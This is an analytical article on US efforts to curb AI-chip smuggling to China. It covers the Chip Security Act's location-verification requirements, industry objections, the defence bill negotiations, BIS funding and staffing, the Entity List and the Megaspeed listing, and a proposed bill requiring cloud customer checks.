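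Finally, somebody may try to fake the reply. Because a cheat cannot shorten the delay, a chip in Beijing can appear close to Singapore only if a device closer to Singapore answers for it. Whether that is practical depends on how well the chip protects its key and whether the server can trust the software on a machine the cheat controls. The method is much more reliable with honest but careless customers than with well-funded smugglers, though it would still raise the smugglers' costs and their risk of being caught.

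### The industry's objections

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, have objected that such requirements would be expensive, that the technology is unproven, and that foreign customers would lose trust in American chips.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to add the work of ten employees at BIS, at a cost of about $12 million through 2031. It also expects the cost to companies to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which it classes a private mandate as expensive. That second estimate covers only the duty of unlicensed companies to supply information. Under the budget rules, the conditions of an export licence do not count as mandates, so the estimate leaves out the cost of the mechanisms themselves, which is most of what worries the industry.

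Nvidia has since provided better evidence on cost. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, location software that customers could choose to install. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data centre processors. It relies partly on communication delay, as a ping does, and partly on data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Location software therefore looks cheap for Nvidia's customers. Regular inspections of hundreds of sites would probably cost more, and smaller chip designers would have to build or buy their own tool.

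The same software weakens the claim that the technology is unproven. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the House bill, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster's one-sided account of a private conversation is weaker evidence than Nvidia's own product. Neither shows that the checks would work against owners who try to defeat them, which the customers who volunteered for Fleet Intelligence presumably had no reason to do.

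On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors. One reason for Congress to legislate anyway is that Nvidia has given no start date and could drop the policy later. The policy also covers only one type of customer, while alleged smugglers have posed as other businesses, including a Florida property company. The Act would apply to every exporter of covered chips, including Nvidia's competitors.

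The objection about trust is the hardest to test. A foreign government may not want equipment in its data centres that reports to an American server, especially if it suspects that Washington could switch it off. Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers could exploit them. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over possible security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The original bill gave some reason for this worry, since it required Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

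Huizenga's June version drops that study. It also specifies that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This is a substantial concession but not a prohibition, because Commerce might still find the authority elsewhere. The concession also limits what the Act can achieve, because if smuggled chips keep working, detection helps only when it leads to a prosecution or cuts off the smuggler's next order.

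Supporters reply that verification could make sales easier. The original bill suggested it could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. At least one seller finds this plausible. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about delays and about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. Buyers may well accept tracking if they would otherwise wait a long time for a licence or be refused one.

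### Critics who want a stricter bill

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill requires too little and takes too long. If President Trump signed it in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2027. Better ones might take until about the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to finish its study and up to two more to act on it, if it chose to act.

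Industry replies that Commerce needs time to consult and to avoid writing a rule that nobody can follow. That argument is more convincing for new hardware than for software that Nvidia's customers already run. But the deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster. The bill also limits the first round to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. Congress has taken so long that Nvidia's software now exists and gives Commerce a working example to build on.

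Rehman's point about inspections is stronger. The text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random or at short notice. A dishonest owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can bring chips back for the day or borrow similar ones, although checking serial numbers would make borrowing harder. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rules, but some governments might refuse to let American inspectors in without notice.

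Together, pings and inspections would make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Daily pings can show which sites have changed, and inspectors can then check the machines and customer records there. The bill allows this combination but does not require it. It also does not require Commerce to keep a central record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which Rehman wants to make compulsory. Without such a record, BIS would find it harder to notice several small buyers sending chips to the same place.

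### The defence bill

Since the committee vote, the bill's supporters have tried to pass it through the NDAA, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add it and two other chip measures, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

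In his letter of 12 November with Mast and Crawford, Moolenaar pressed them to include the chip bills. Five days later, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving such measures out to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

In the Senate, the obstacle was Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee handles export controls. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). At that day's hearing with Huang, he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", as Mollman reported. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that House and Senate leaders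 had already agreed to include the measures.

The package has three parts. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", in Faisal's description, so the bill seems to have kept the choice of mechanisms through the negotiations. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, said at the hearing that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", but if Faisal's description is right, Commerce could require inventory monitoring instead.

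As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final NDAA text, though Bloomberg reported that they could do so within days. The Chip Security Act is likely to be in it, but it is not yet law and its exact wording is unknown. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. If negotiators leave the Chip Security Act out, it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. A member would then have to reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control and Huizenga will have left.

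## Commerce's enforcement: budget, staff and the Entity List

Location checks would show BIS which chips had stopped responding, but someone would still have to find out why. Moolenaar called for more funding for the agency in his April 2025 report on DeepSeek. Three weeks earlier, the White House budget office had withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, about a tenth of the agency's budget. According to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee both challenged the decision.

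Moolenaar has some direct influence over this money as one of about 60 members of the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the House's version of the BIS budget.

### The budget

BIS's budget for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, was $191 million, including the $20 million that the administration withheld. Weeks after withholding that money, the administration asked Congress to increase the bureau's budget by 59 percent.

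| Fiscal year | Administration's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million | pending in November 2026 |

The House and Senate figures for 2026 come from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). In the end, Congress granted $44 million of the $112 million increase. President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). That was almost four months into the fiscal year it funded, and such a delay makes it hard for an agency to recruit investigators.

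The 2027 request has done better so far. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the House figure for BIS at the full $450 million. The same bill would cut the agency that promotes American exports by $142 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the Senate figure for BIS at $36 million less than the House's, which would still raise the bureau's budget by about three quarters.

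The request for 290 more enforcement agents has drawn most of the attention. The agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS also wants 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to judge which products need a licence and testify at trials. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives the overall figure as 1,077 positions. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027, Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* treats all 1,077 as additions, but the number is more likely the agency's total after the expansion.

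The shortage is probably worst abroad. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank behind the 140,000-chip estimate, has noted that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Southeast Asia alone has 11 countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* reports that the agency plans to expand its overseas operations. Agents posted abroad would probably do more to curb reshipping than the same number in American cities.

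### Would more money reduce smuggling?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. They might, but that is a poor reason to hire them. Large fines come from large companies with assets and a reputation to protect. BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate in 2023 over hard drives sold to Huawei. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have nothing worth seizing by the time an agent finds it. If BIS had to justify its staff by the fines they brought in, it would have a reason to pursue careless American exporters ahead of smugglers. Fines would also fall if enforcement deterred violations.

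The better argument for the money is Commerce's workload. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress in April to approve the whole increase. Since then, Commerce has added five countries to those that need chip licences, which gives its staff more applications to review. The Chip Security Act would add more work, especially if Commerce chose inspections over location pings.

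It is much harder to say whether a bigger budget would reduce chip smuggling, because there is no reliable count of smuggled chips to compare with spending over time. The argument that it would is mostly common sense: more inspectors can visit more sites, and a smuggler who expects a visit faces a higher risk.

The Megaspeed case suggests that money may not be the main problem. Commerce inspected the company in June 2025 but took 17 months to put it on the Entity List. A shortage of analysts may have slowed the case, and officials may have wanted to protect the criminal investigation. But BIS already knew about the company, and adding a name to the list costs little. Extra staff would help most with similar companies that BIS hasn't noticed.

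How BIS uses its existing staff also matters. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes rising penalties alongside less government training and outreach. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise finds Commerce engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. Cutting outreach could cost more than it saves. Agents usually arrive after the chips have gone, but a distributor that recognizes a suspicious order can refuse it before anything ships, at almost no cost to the government.

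### How a company gets onto the Entity List

Congress has no vote on the Entity List, so Moolenaar can only press the administration to add a company. The decision belongs to the End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It works roughly as follows:

1. A member agency proposes a company.
2. The committee votes. A majority is enough to add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.
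3. BIS publishes the addition in the Federal Register, the government's official record of new rules. It does not have to warn the company or invite comments first.
4. From then on, anyone sending the company the items covered by its entry needs a licence.

The standard of evidence is well below a criminal court's. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's wording, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

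For most additions of this kind, BIS reviews licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. This falls short of a ban, and how strict it is depends on the officials reviewing the application. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that before the Trump administration, officials had been rubber-stamping licences even for companies on the Entity List.

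BIS can also extend a listed company's licence requirement to certain products made outside the United States, as it did with a designation for Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics in September 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). This matters for chips because much of their manufacturing is in Asia.

The Entity List covered more than 3,400 entities by September 2025, according to Kharon, a company that researches corporate ownership. New shell companies can still form faster than BIS can list them, because registering one takes days, while BIS may need years to gather facts and get a proposal through four departments.

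The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023, for example, but had to add six subsidiaries in March 2025, including some that had helped get around the first listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. The delay probably did more harm with Sophgo, the chip designer that Moolenaar calls a front for Huawei. BIS listed a group of Sophgo companies in January 2025, partly because of the risk that they would divert chips to Huawei, but if Moolenaar's figure of millions of dies is right, most of the damage had already happened by then.

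### The suspended rule on affiliates

BIS tried to fix the problem of subsidiaries with a rule that took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule automatically extended the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Exporters would have had to look into their customers' ownership instead of only checking names against a list. Kharon estimated that a 50 percent rule could reach thousands more companies.

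The rule had been in force for six weeks when Commerce suspended it for a year from 10 November, as part of the trade truce that resulted from President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). In return, China paused planned export controls of its own, including on rare earths. As the suspension neared its end, Commerce extended it to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule will take effect again after that date unless Commerce acts again.

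An extension of only two months suggests that the administration still regards the rule as something to bargain with. That supports Moolenaar's general argument for putting controls into statute, since a president can't suspend an act of Congress in a trade deal unless the act lets him.

But the affiliates rule would have limited value against smugglers. It would catch subsidiaries that a listed company openly owns, whether they are honest or a lazy attempt at evasion, but not a front company whose shares are in a friend's name or a buyer whose real owner isn't on the list. Nothing made public so far suggests that a listed company owned half of Megaspeed, so the rule would probably not have stopped its purchases.

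### Megaspeed and six other companies

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that these were the first additions since October 2025. The trade truce with China, which began around then, is a more likely reason for the 13-month gap than a lack of candidates.

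BIS cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS did not find that any diversion had taken place. It also did not identify any chips that had reached a forbidden user. The listing is therefore weak evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips, because the law lets officials list a company they only suspect of doing so.

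Four of the seven companies carry the Megaspeed name or belong to Megaspeed: the parent in Singapore, a Thai company, and two listed under Malaysia, including a subsidiary called Speedmatrix. With the affiliates rule suspended, BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to cover, and a new one would not be covered until BIS added it.

Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to a Reuters report cited by Bot Mutiny. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would pursue all legal avenues. A legal challenge could reveal how much evidence BIS has. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore did not want companies to use it as "a conduit" around American controls, and that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing.

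The listing covers all items subject to American export rules, including software and technology as well as chips. Megaspeed may therefore have trouble maintaining the servers it already owns, though the listing does not require it to return them. For future purchases, the listing mainly affects suppliers other than Nvidia, because Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. If BIS had listed the company soon after the inspection, the large Blackwell shipment of November 2025 would have needed a licence.

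### The administration's record and the request to Kessler

The administration defends its enforcement by pointing to 17 defendants in six investigations and to larger penalties. Kessler also called penalties under earlier administrations "anemic" in his July testimony, though the Biden-era Seagate penalty doesn't fit that description. The current administration has also won large settlements. Cadence, a maker of chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

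These totals measure enforcement effort better than results. Some defendants may be acquitted, and more prosecutions could mean more smuggling, better detection or both. Penalties against companies that sold hard drives or design software are weak evidence of whether AI chips are still being smuggled.

Moolenaar's main complaint is about Commerce's willingness to act. In a letter of 12 November, which the House Select Committee on China published, the three chairmen asked Kessler to appear before Congress but did not subpoena him. Kessler had testified before Mast's committee only four months earlier.

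Kessler is the right person to ask why 17 months passed between the inspection and the listing, the most important gap in the public account. BIS may have lacked evidence, or it may have held back for the prosecutors or for the trade talks. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and only a lack of evidence would be mainly a staffing problem.

The new chip rule came four days after the chairmen's letter, and the listing came 11 days after it. It can't have started the work on either, because the Megaspeed investigation long predated the letter and a rule as long as the one on remote access takes months to write. The letter and the publicity around Nvidia may have affected the timing.

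### The June 2026 bill on American cloud companies

On 26 June 2026, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also announced a bill that would give cloud companies some of the work of finding out who uses the chips. It would require American cloud companies to check whether specified foreign entities were using data centres in the United States to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). Banks have long had to make similar checks under "know your customer" rules. Gottheimer said the bill would give companies the legal clarity to report misuse.

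The bill is meant to close a gap in the November rule. The restrictions on renting in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) apply to chips sent to data centres overseas. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent thousands of chips in Malaysia might try to rent chips in Virginia that were never exported. Moolenaar said the Chinese were already seeking "backdoor access to U.S. data centers".

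He described the remedy as "simply verifying the identity" of users, but this is harder than it sounds because a shell company has a real registration and bank account. Cloud companies have an advantage over chip sellers because they deal with customers for months and can see how much computing they use, who pays and where they connect from. The checks would work much better if the final text required cloud companies to examine customers' ownership and behaviour as well as their names.

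The bill as described is also narrower than Moolenaar's rhetoric about stopping China's AI build-out. It concerns training, so it might not cover a Chinese company that rents American chips only to run a finished model. It would require checks on customers, but some other rule would have to forbid the rental. At the end of June the bill had no title or number. It is separate from the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend Commerce's export control powers to renting. The three chairmen wanted that act included in the defence bill.
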